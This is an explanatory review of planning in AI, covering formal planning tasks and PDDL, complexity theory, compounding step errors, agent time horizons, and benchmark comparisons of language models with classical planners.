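# Planning ability in AI agents: how often their plans fail, and what better planning does when the objective is flawed

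## What a plan is and the ways it can fail

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the subject to around 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot to act on its own. For decades, plans came from classical planners, programs that search a formal description of a task for actions that reach the goal. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write plans too, and developers use them to build agents that carry out long jobs such as writing software.

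These plans fail in several ways, and a single failure rate can refer to any of them. An example with one truck shows the differences.

### The delivery task

A truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to get to London. (The example is close to one that Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use to introduce the field.) Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition of a planning task as five things, $\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$:

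- $S$ is the set of states, a state being one complete way for things to stand. The truck can be in Paris or London, and the package can be in Paris, in London or inside the truck, so there are six states.
- $A$ is the set of actions. Here there are also six: drive to London, drive to Paris, and load or unload the package in either city.
- $\gamma$ is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state. For many pairs it gives nothing, which means that the action is impossible in that state. The truck can always drive to the other city, but it can load only where the package is and unload only a package it carries. Of the 36 pairings of a state with an action, ten lead somewhere.
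- $s_0$ is the starting state, with truck and package both in Paris.
- $G$ is the set of goal states. Two states qualify, because the package has to be in London and nobody specified where the truck should end up.

A plan is a list of actions. It is executable if every action is possible when its turn comes, and valid if it also leaves the world in a goal state.

Classical planning, as Aiello and Georgievski describe it, assumes that the planner knows the starting state completely, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that only the planner's own actions change the world. In a delivery problem, for example, trucks don't break down and nobody steals the package. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they let a program determine, without human judgement, whether a plan is valid.

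Six states fit on the back of an envelope. Real tasks don't: with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million different ways to load a container onto a truck. So people write templates for actions instead of listing them, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Loading looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?pkg ?trk ?city)
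  :precondition (and (package-at ?pkg ?city)
                     (truck-at ?trk ?city))
  :effect (and (inside ?pkg ?trk)
               (not (package-at ?pkg ?city))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for a particular package, truck and city. The preconditions are the facts that must be true before the action can happen. Here, the package and truck must be in the same city. The effects are the facts the action makes true and, after `not`, those it makes false. A state is the set of facts that are true, and applying an action removes some facts and adds others. A PDDL description has two files, one with the action templates and one with the particular objects, starting state and goal.

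The notation descends from *STRIPS*, a problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that had to find its way around and rearrange objects. A committee led by Drew McDermott later published the manual for *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) so that all entrants in a planning competition could work on the same problems.

PDDL follows the STRIPS convention that an action's description lists only what the action changes, and everything else stays as it was. This matters for anyone tracking a long plan. Nilsson and Fikes adopted the convention because an earlier system, based purely on logic, needed explicit rules for everything an action left unchanged.

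### Four plans

| Stated goal | Actions, in order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Package in London | Load in Paris; drive to London; unload in London | The package is in London |
| Package in London | Drive to London; load in Paris; unload in London | The plan breaks down at the loading, since the truck has left Paris |
| Package in London | Load in Paris; drive to London | The truck arrives with the package still inside |
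| Truck in London | Drive to London | The truck arrives empty |

The plan to load, drive and then unload is valid. The plan to drive first is infeasible because it contains a precondition violation, an attempt at an action whose requirements don't hold. A person skimming it might well approve it, because it has the same three actions in a different order. A plan is also infeasible if it breaks a hard constraint, such as a budget, even if the truck could physically make every move.

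The plan that stops before unloading is harder to catch because every action works and produces no error messages. Someone has to compare the final state with the goal to find the fault. Both this plan and the infeasible one are failing plans, meaning that neither achieves its goal.

The empty truck is a different kind of failure, because the plan can be valid while the goal is misstated. If the owner wanted the truck and its package in London but wrote down only the truck, driving straight there is a valid plan for the stated goal. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) define this situation in the same formal terms. A stated goal is misaligned with the true one if at least one sequence of actions achieves the first without achieving the second. Their example is a household robot that is asked for tea and makes it with the nearest leaves, which are poor, when the user was hoping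 for good ones. They attribute much of the problem to the user's mental picture of the agent. People imagine how the agent will pursue a goal and leave out of the stated goal whatever the imagined agent takes care of, as the truck's owner presumably did by picturing a loaded truck.

A verifier, the program that checks plans, can't catch this error because it can compare the plan only with the stated goal. A better planner doesn't help either. The shortest way to get the truck to London is to drive there, so a planner that always finds the shortest plan will always leave the package behind, while a less capable one might load it by chance. "Truck in London" is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants.

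All four plans are for solvable tasks. If the road were closed, the truck could never leave Paris. The package could then only be on the ground in Paris or in the truck in Paris, and neither is a goal state, so no valid plan would exist and the task would be unsolvable. A system with an infeasible plan should look for a different one, unless the task is unsolvable, in which case it should say so and stop. An observer can easily confuse an infeasible plan with an unsolvable task, because a system that attempts an unsolvable task will often produce an infeasible plan.

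Small edits can make a solvable task unsolvable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did this by, for instance, removing the only truck in the destination city, or asking for a tower whose blocks rest on each other in a circle. They also track the mistake of declaring a task unsolvable when a valid plan exists, which they call false abstention.

### What a planner can guarantee

The simplest classical planner searches forward from the starting state. It lists the actions whose preconditions hold, tries one, and repeats from the resulting state. In the delivery task, it might drive to London first. The only possible action there is to drive back, which leads to a state it has already visited, so it backtracks and tries loading the package instead. It then drives to London, unloads, and stops because the package is in London.

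A planner that follows this procedure is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid, because it uses only actions whose preconditions hold and returns a plan only when it reaches a goal state. It is also complete, meaning that it will find a valid plan if there is one, because it stops without a plan only after searching every state it can reach. If the search finishes without finding a plan, that proves the task is unsolvable. However, large tasks can have far too many states for the search to finish.

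Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. They address unsoundness by running every plan through VAL, a standard verifier, and discarding those that fail. This makes the model and verifier together sound, at least with respect to the stated goal. The combination is still incomplete, because discarding bad plans doesn't produce good ones, and the model's failure to find a valid plan doesn't prove that none exists.

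Planners also differ in how good a plan has to be. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one of the shortest, or one with the lowest total weight if actions are weighted differently. Driving to London and back before loading the package gives a valid plan with five actions, when three would be enough. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) measures this waste as the number of surplus actions divided by the length of an optimal plan, which is two thirds here. A satisficing test would count the plan with the detour as a success. Corrêa and colleagues use that standard and score systems by coverage, the number of tasks for which a system finds a valid plan.

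### How a language model comes to write a plan

A large language model is a neural network, trained on an enormous amount of text, that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) argues that a model's plan is therefore partly a piece of language, so both the form of the request and the logic of the task can influence it.

Corrêa and colleagues give the model the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other kinds of task, and a checklist that includes a reminder that each action must be possible when its turn comes. The model then writes out a list of actions. Recent models first write a long stretch of reasoning, in which they can try out moves and keep track of where things are. Bohnet and colleagues measure how much computation a plan took by counting these reasoning tokens. A forward-search planner could never write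 the plan that loads in Paris after driving to London, because it chooses each action from a list of those possible at that point. A language model has no such list unless it works one out correctly in its own text.

A model that returns a finished plan in this way is planning offline, which means it writes the whole plan before acting. A model planning online chooses one action, reads the result, and then chooses the next. Online planning needs a surrounding program that passes each action to a tool, adds the result to the text the model reads, and prompts the model for the next action. The model and this program together make a language model agent. In ReAct, a common design, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and then one tool call on every turn. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that act on an environment like this, though many people use it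 for anything that contains a language model.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use a test environment that separates calls that only look, such as asking where the truck is, from calls that change something. Working online ought to be no harder than working offline, because an agent can write a complete plan privately and then follow it step by step. They prove that, given enough calls, this does at least as well as the offline plan would have done. In a classical task, where nothing moves by itself, looking is useful mainly for catching the agent's own mistakes about the state. With real roads and packages, it would also reveal what had changed since the agent made its plan.

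### Reading a failure rate

The same run of the same model can yield very different failure rates. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested each system offline on 40 solvable and ten unsolvable tasks, with one attempt at each. The figures below come from two of their set-ups. In one, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) was told to reason step by step before planning. In the other, Google's smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked directly for the plan. Both models are old as of late 2026, and neither does the extended reasoning of newer ones, so the figures should not be used to judge current ability.

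| What counts as failure | Out of | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is not an executable plan | 40 solvable tasks | 8 (20%) | 22 (55%) |
| The output is not a valid plan | 40 solvable tasks | 9 (22.5%) | 30 (75%) |
| The answer is wrong, on either kind of task | all 50 tasks | 16 (32%) | 40 (80%) |
| The system misses that no plan exists | 10 unsolvable tasks | 7 (70%) | 10 (100%) |

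GPT-4o's failure rate is nearly the same whether failure means an impossible action or a missed goal, because only one of its plans ran to the end without reaching the goal. Flash-Lite's rate differs by 20 percentage points between the two definitions. GPT-4o's 22.5% failure rate also doesn't show that it missed seven of the ten impossible tasks.

Failure rates can also be counted per action instead of per plan. If half of a hundred twenty-action plans each contain one impossible action, half the plans fail, but 97.5% of the actions are possible. The failure rate also depends on the test's rules. In the online tests of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a single impossible action ends the attempt, because they reason that such an action might be dangerous or illegal in real use. They acknowledge that merely reporting the error instead would favour the agents. Tests of everyday plans, such as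 trips, are often stricter still and require a plan to satisfy every constraint on a list.

The problem remains even when papers use the same terms. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) uses "soundness" for a check that ignores whether a plan reaches the goal, and "validity" for a check that includes the goal. *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025), which tests plans in the video game Minecraft, calls a single plan sound if all its steps work, and uses "completeness" for the share of the necessary materials and tools that the plan obtains. Under either definition of soundness, the plan that gets the truck to London but never unloads it is sound. The plan for the truck that arrives empty would pass every one of these measures, because it achieves the goal the owner wrote down.

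## Theory: why planning is hard and why long plans fail

A forward search solves the delivery task easily because there are only six states. But each additional fact that can be true or false doubles the number of possible states, and 300 such facts allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A good planner skips nearly all of them, though complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any method could always skip enough.

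### How hard planning can get

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

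Bylander shows that modest memory is enough by giving a procedure that looks for a plan of at most $N$ steps. It tries every state as the halfway point, then does the same for each half. It stores only about $\log_2 N$ halfway points at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of combinations. He also shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning each elementary move of a memory-limited computer into an action. A planner that solved every STRIPS task quickly could then quickly predict the outcome of any such computation.

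The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, which is enough to describe loading a truck. It depends on actions that make facts false, because plans can be exponentially long with such actions, while the shortest plan without them never needs more steps than there are facts. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk adds little to the puzzle's description but roughly doubles the length of the shortest plan, which takes $2^D - 1$ moves for $D$ disks.

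How hard a task is also depends on how good the plan has to be. In Blocksworld, the planner rearranges towers of blocks on a table by moving one uncovered block at a time. Finding some plan is easy, because the planner can put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. (NP-hard problems also have no known fast method, though PSPACE-complete ones are probably harder still.) Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty to deadlocks, in which blocks are in each other's way and the planner has to choose which to set aside. Near-optimal plans, however, can be found quickly. The programs in Slaney and Thiebaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* handle ten thousand blocks in a second, and their plans are at worst twice the optimal length.

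These theorems concern the worst case. If the usual belief about PSPACE is right, no planner, human or machine, can be fast and correct on every task, but a typical task may still be easy. Delivery tasks with open roads and unlimited fuel use actions of the type that Bylander proved hard in general, yet they are easy because a truck can carry the packages one by one. Bylander explicitly set aside heuristic methods, which work efficiently on "most, but not all, instances". Complexity is therefore a poor explanation for a system's failures at Blocksworld when any valid plan would do.

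### How small error rates add up

An agent can fail at a long task even when every step is easy. If a plan has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, and one failed step ruins the plan, then the whole plan succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
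| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.93% | 93% | 50% | 990 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to show that an agent completes a task of length $\ln s / \ln p$ with probability $s$. The paper uses this result to argue that short tests understate progress. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same probability.

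If an agent notices and fixes a share $c$ of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)c$. An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine errors in ten performs like one that is right 99.9% of the time, so its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This only works if the errors are reversible and the repairs are safe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that, after a restart, repeated actions they had already completed, including payments. The review also cites recovery tests in which at least half of simple retries had duplicate effects.

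Correlation between errors can raise or lower a plan's success rate. Suppose 100 runs of a 100-step plan contain 100 errors in total, an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs succeed. If they all fall in one run, 99 succeed, and if every run has exactly one, none succeeds. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) makes the same point about agents that calculate value-added tax. Errors that cluster on the same difficult cases raise overall accuracy above the product of the steps' accuracies, while errors that are scattered across cases, or introduced when one agent hands work to another, lower it.

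### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The evaluation organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the agent succeeds at it half the time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method). Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that $p^n$ explains these data if $n$ is the number of minutes of human work instead of the number of steps. An agent would then have a half-life, and doubling a task's length would square its chance of success.

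If the failure rate is constant, the horizon for 80% success should be about 0.32 of the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the noise. The prediction fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts 6% success at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

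Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task. In these fits, the risk fell for every model, and it fell faster for humans. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. But the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's own curve, and Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is only a twentieth of METR's. Anyone who needs an agent to be 99% reliable therefore can't get a trustworthy task length from these fits.

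Such curves can also show a falling risk when no individual task is getting safer, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 50%. The average risk is 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because the attempts still going are increasingly those on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that the curves METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a risk that rises within each task.

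Repeated attempts at the same task help because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk of failure in any of the main analyses. For several of the strongest models, the estimates pointed to a rising risk. This interpretation assumes, among other things, that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were a short task on their own.

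Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic and found that it did not hold. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. On another open model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The tasks are artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's, but the results show that $p$ can depend on $n$. Raising a step's measured reliability in a short task to a power could therefore overestimate success on a long one.

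### When the plan comes ready-made

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to devise one. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and no decisions to make. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its accuracy on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. An agent with a constant 99% success rate per step would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

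The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. This caused models to make more mistakes on later turns, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as more errors were inserted. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

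Self-conditioning can't explain an agent's first mistake, because there is no earlier error to influence it. It can affect later steps, so it matters for any task in which the agent can recover. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising risk of error. However, the first error usually came about a third of the way through and agents rarely recovered, so the lasting effects of early mistakes may explain part of the fall.

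Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the assumption that errors are independent in long, repetitive tasks. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model attends to its text add up, and the model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula predicts that accuracy stays near perfect up to some length and then declines, more slowly than exponentially at great lengths. They tested it on eight tasks and three models from 2025, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one, a failure they attribute to effects the formula leaves out.

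These results concern execution, but they are also relevant to planning. A model that plans offline has to track the state in its own text, and one tracking error can lead it to include an action whose preconditions aren't met.

### A million steps without an error

The reasoning models of 2025 usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made a separate call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

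At each step, their program collected answers until one was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If the model is right with probability $p$ above one half, its samples are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

When $p$ is 99%, a lead of four votes gives about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, while a single answer per move gives almost no chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of three because the model's error rate was well under 1%. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often signalled confused reasoning that could produce the same mistake repeatedly. One move still took 18 rounds of sampling.

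The experiment shows that a process made of unreliable steps can still be reliable overall. But the researchers supplied the strategy and chose how to divide the task, so the result isn't evidence that the model can plan.

Voting also relies on the model being right more often than not at every step. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a theorem for voters who share training or blind spots. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that what they share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Adding more votes can't reduce the error below that limit.

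Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this limit in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. The puzzle takes only 168 moves with 12 pieces on each side. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and used the same kind of step-by-step voting, but only 16% of runs succeeded. The model almost never erred on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few, so voting chose the wrong move. They raised success to 56% by having the model work out eight moves ahead when votes disagreed and by combining forecasts from neighbouring positions. The difficult moves differed between models, so they suggest that mixing models might help.

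So a million uniformly easy steps were easier to complete than 168 steps that included a few bad ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right, because the formula gives a good first estimate but a plan's worst step can matter more than its length.

### Can a model that writes one token at a time plan?

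Some researchers have argued that language models can't plan because of how they work. In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that every token carries some risk of leaving the set of acceptable answers, so the chance that an answer stays acceptable shrinks exponentially with its length. This follows mathematically from the argument's assumptions, but whether they hold for real models is an empirical question. Sinha and colleagues make similar assumptions only as an illustration: errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and are never corrected. Their own experiments contradict the constant rate. A model can also recover from a wrong token by noticing a bad move in its reasoning and trying another.

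Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, argues that language models retrieve plausible plans instead of working them out, because they do a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and planning can require a search of unpredictable length. He concludes that models should propose plans for external verifiers to check.

The argument from computation is sound for a model that has to answer immediately. If PSPACE problems have no fast method, Bylander's theorem implies that no network can reliably decide in a single token whether an arbitrary task is solvable. But a model that writes out its reasoning gets more computation with every token and can use the text as memory. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that this makes the underlying transformer more capable. For each task they study, some setting of the transformer's parameters would solve it, given unlimited precision and text.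 The proofs show only that such settings exist, not that training finds them. Some planning tasks would presumably still need an impractical amount of reasoning, as they would with a classical planner.

The practical gain is large, though. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, did at most six. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, did over 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, did 2,176.

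Tools extend this further. Pushkin and Abbé cite an earlier finding that models that fail to write out a puzzle's solution move by move can write a short program that produces it. An agent could also hand a formal task to a classical planner and get the planner's guarantees, provided the agent describes the task correctly. The tool is then arguably doing the planning, which matters when judging the language model but matters less when judging the agent, because the agent includes its tools.

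The claim that language models cannot plan is unproven, and its broad form is doubtful because Corrêa and colleagues report models that rival leading classical planners on formal tasks. It is also unproven that these models search for plans in any general way, since they could produce a valid plan from memory of similar tasks.

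## Tests with formal tasks whose plans a program can check

Formal tasks give the clearest evidence on how often language models plan successfully, because a program can check whether each plan is valid. Results have improved quickly since GPT-3, which couldn't rearrange five blocks. The best model of early 2026 solved more competition-style tasks than the leading classical planners. Models did much worse on several other tests, partly because of which models were tested and partly because of the tests' rules.

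### How a test runs

Researchers begin with a generator, a program that builds random tasks of a chosen size. For Blocksworld, it might stack some blocks at random and pick another random arrangement as the goal. The tasks need to be new because problems from past planning competitions are online, so a model's training data may include them and their solutions.

The model gets each task in PDDL or English and returns a list of actions, which a parser extracts. A test can count a valid plan as a failure because of its formatting. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) had another model translate the answers of OpenAI's o1-preview into PDDL, because o1-preview didn't always follow formatting instructions.

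A verifier such as VAL then replays the plan step by step. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, VAL also output the first impossible step and its unmet preconditions.

Low coverage could mean that the tasks are hard, so careful studies run classical planners on the same tasks. Every task without a valid plan counts as a failure. A sound planner fails by running out of time or memory and returning nothing, whereas a language model can also return a plan that doesn't work.

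Many tests include an obfuscated version of each task, with random strings in place of the meaningful names. The load action from the delivery task might become:

```
(:action k3vd
  :parameters (?a ?b ?c)
  :precondition (and (r81t ?a ?c)
                     (m5qz ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (w0je ?a ?b)
               (not (r81t ?a ?c))))
```

Obfuscating the names leaves the task's structure the same, so every valid plan for the original has an exact counterpart in the obfuscated version. Classical planners don't use the meanings of names, so the change doesn't affect them. If a language model does worse on the obfuscated version, the original names must have been helping it.

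### Why researchers concluded that language models couldn't plan

*PlanBench* (2022), from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, was the standard test for several years. Its most widely used part is a set of 600 Blocksworld tasks, which have three to five blocks and take two to 16 steps to solve. In early tests reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT solved none of the five-block tasks, and none of their valid plans had more than eight steps.

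By September 2024, models were doing better on the plain version of Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the models without extended reasoning, failed on 224 of the 600 tasks (37%), and GPT-4o failed on 387 (65%). On Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version of the same tasks, the best model without extended reasoning was GPT-4, which failed on 574 of 600 (96%).

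Kambhampati's group took the gap as evidence of retrieval rather than reasoning. Language models translate well, so a model that could reason about blocks should solve the obfuscated tasks if given a dictionary from the strange names to the usual ones. The researchers put one in the prompt, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the tasks.

Results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with extended reasoning, weakened this argument but did not refute it. The model failed on only 13 of the 600 plain tasks (2%), but on 283 of the Mystery tasks (47%) and on 376 (63%) when the researchers used completely random strings. It also failed on 76% of 110 larger plain tasks, which had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller evaluation, found a similar gap in a second domain, where o1-preview failed on 6% of 200 plain tasks and 48% of the obfuscated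 ones.

The classical planner Fast Downward, running on a personal computer, solved every task in the sets of 600, taking about a quarter of a second per task. Running o1-preview on a hundred tasks cost $42.

PlanBench has since become too easy to separate the strongest models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) covers four PlanBench task sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and an obfuscated delivery domain. Without help from a classical planner, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of tasks on average, and its score varied very little between sets. Smaller and older models were less reliable, with GPT-5-mini averaging 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75%.

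### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, while theirs have up to 477 and can take more than a thousand steps. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is a common baseline.

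Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The failure rates below count every task for which a system produced no valid plan.

| System | Failures, meaningful names | Failures, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 360 (100%) | 360 (100%) |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 340 (94%) | 360 (100%) |
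| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 203 (56%) | 267 (74%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 199 (55%) | 218 (61%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 155 (43%) | 208 (58%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 127 (35%) | 157 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 115 (32%) | 129 (36%) |
| LAMA | 156 (43%) | 156 (43%) |
| DecStar | 133 (37%) | 133 (37%) |
| Scorpion Maidu | 126 (35%) | 126 (35%) |

These results refute the broad claim that language models can't produce valid plans for formal tasks. They are weaker evidence that the model plans better than the best classical planner, because it won by only 11 tasks out of 360, with a single attempt at each. Another draw of tasks might reverse that result, and the choice of domains matters even more.

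| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint tiles in a pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: carry lift passengers | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: gather and send planetary data | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
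| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led overall because it solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains, the classical planner solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when a domain repeats the same pattern of actions, such as making one sandwich after another in Childsnack. They do worse at Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, and at Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a bad push may be impossible to undo.

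In Miconic, the lift can fetch the passengers one by one, so finding a plan takes no clever search, and all three classical planners solved all 45 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on nine. Some tasks had as many as 470 passengers, so the difficulty was probably writing out a very long plan without a mistake.

These models do sometimes get long plans right, though. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for Miconic. If errors were independent, a model would have to get each step right 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of writing a valid plan that long.

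Coverage doesn't account for how much computing power each system uses. The classical planners each ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task. The classical planners might well have solved more tasks on comparable hardware. Corrêa and colleagues also say these planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

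Stronger models have appeared since Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best systems of late 2026 probably fail on fewer than 32% of these tasks. The 32% rate also applies only to tasks of this size, since the same family of models fails on about 3% of PlanBench.

### Invalid plans and missing answers

An invalid plan can do more harm than a missing answer, because a user with no verifier to catch it might act on it. Corrêa and colleagues publish only the number of valid plans, so their 115 failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be invalid plans or missing answers. Some may be missing answers, particularly on the obfuscated tasks, where the model's reasoning sometimes reached the token limit.

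*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine older models and counted failing plans separately from cases where a model returned no plan. The 93 tasks came from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did best, each failing on 34 tasks (37%), while Fast Downward failed on two. Most models nearly always returned a plan, so they failed mainly because their plans didn't work. But o1 sometimes concluded that no solution existed, and two Gemini models ran out of output tokens.

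Goebel and Zips also measured how much of each model's planning could be carried out, dividing the average number of executable actions by the average number planned. The figure was 73% for o1 and 51% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they solved the same number of tasks. It was 14% for Llama 405B. Long plans that fail early lower this percentage, so models that solve equally many tasks can differ greatly in how much of their planning is unusable.

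### Why other tests give worse results

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) separately tests eight skills that a classical planner relies on, using 1,040 questions about 13 domains. One question requires a list of every possible action in a given state. Others concern what an action would change, which facts can never become true, or where a plan first fails. The paper evaluates 15 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

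The scores seem too low for good planning. The best model at listing the possible actions, o1-preview, was right 44% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 25% of the time. No model scored above 13% at naming an action that could never become possible.

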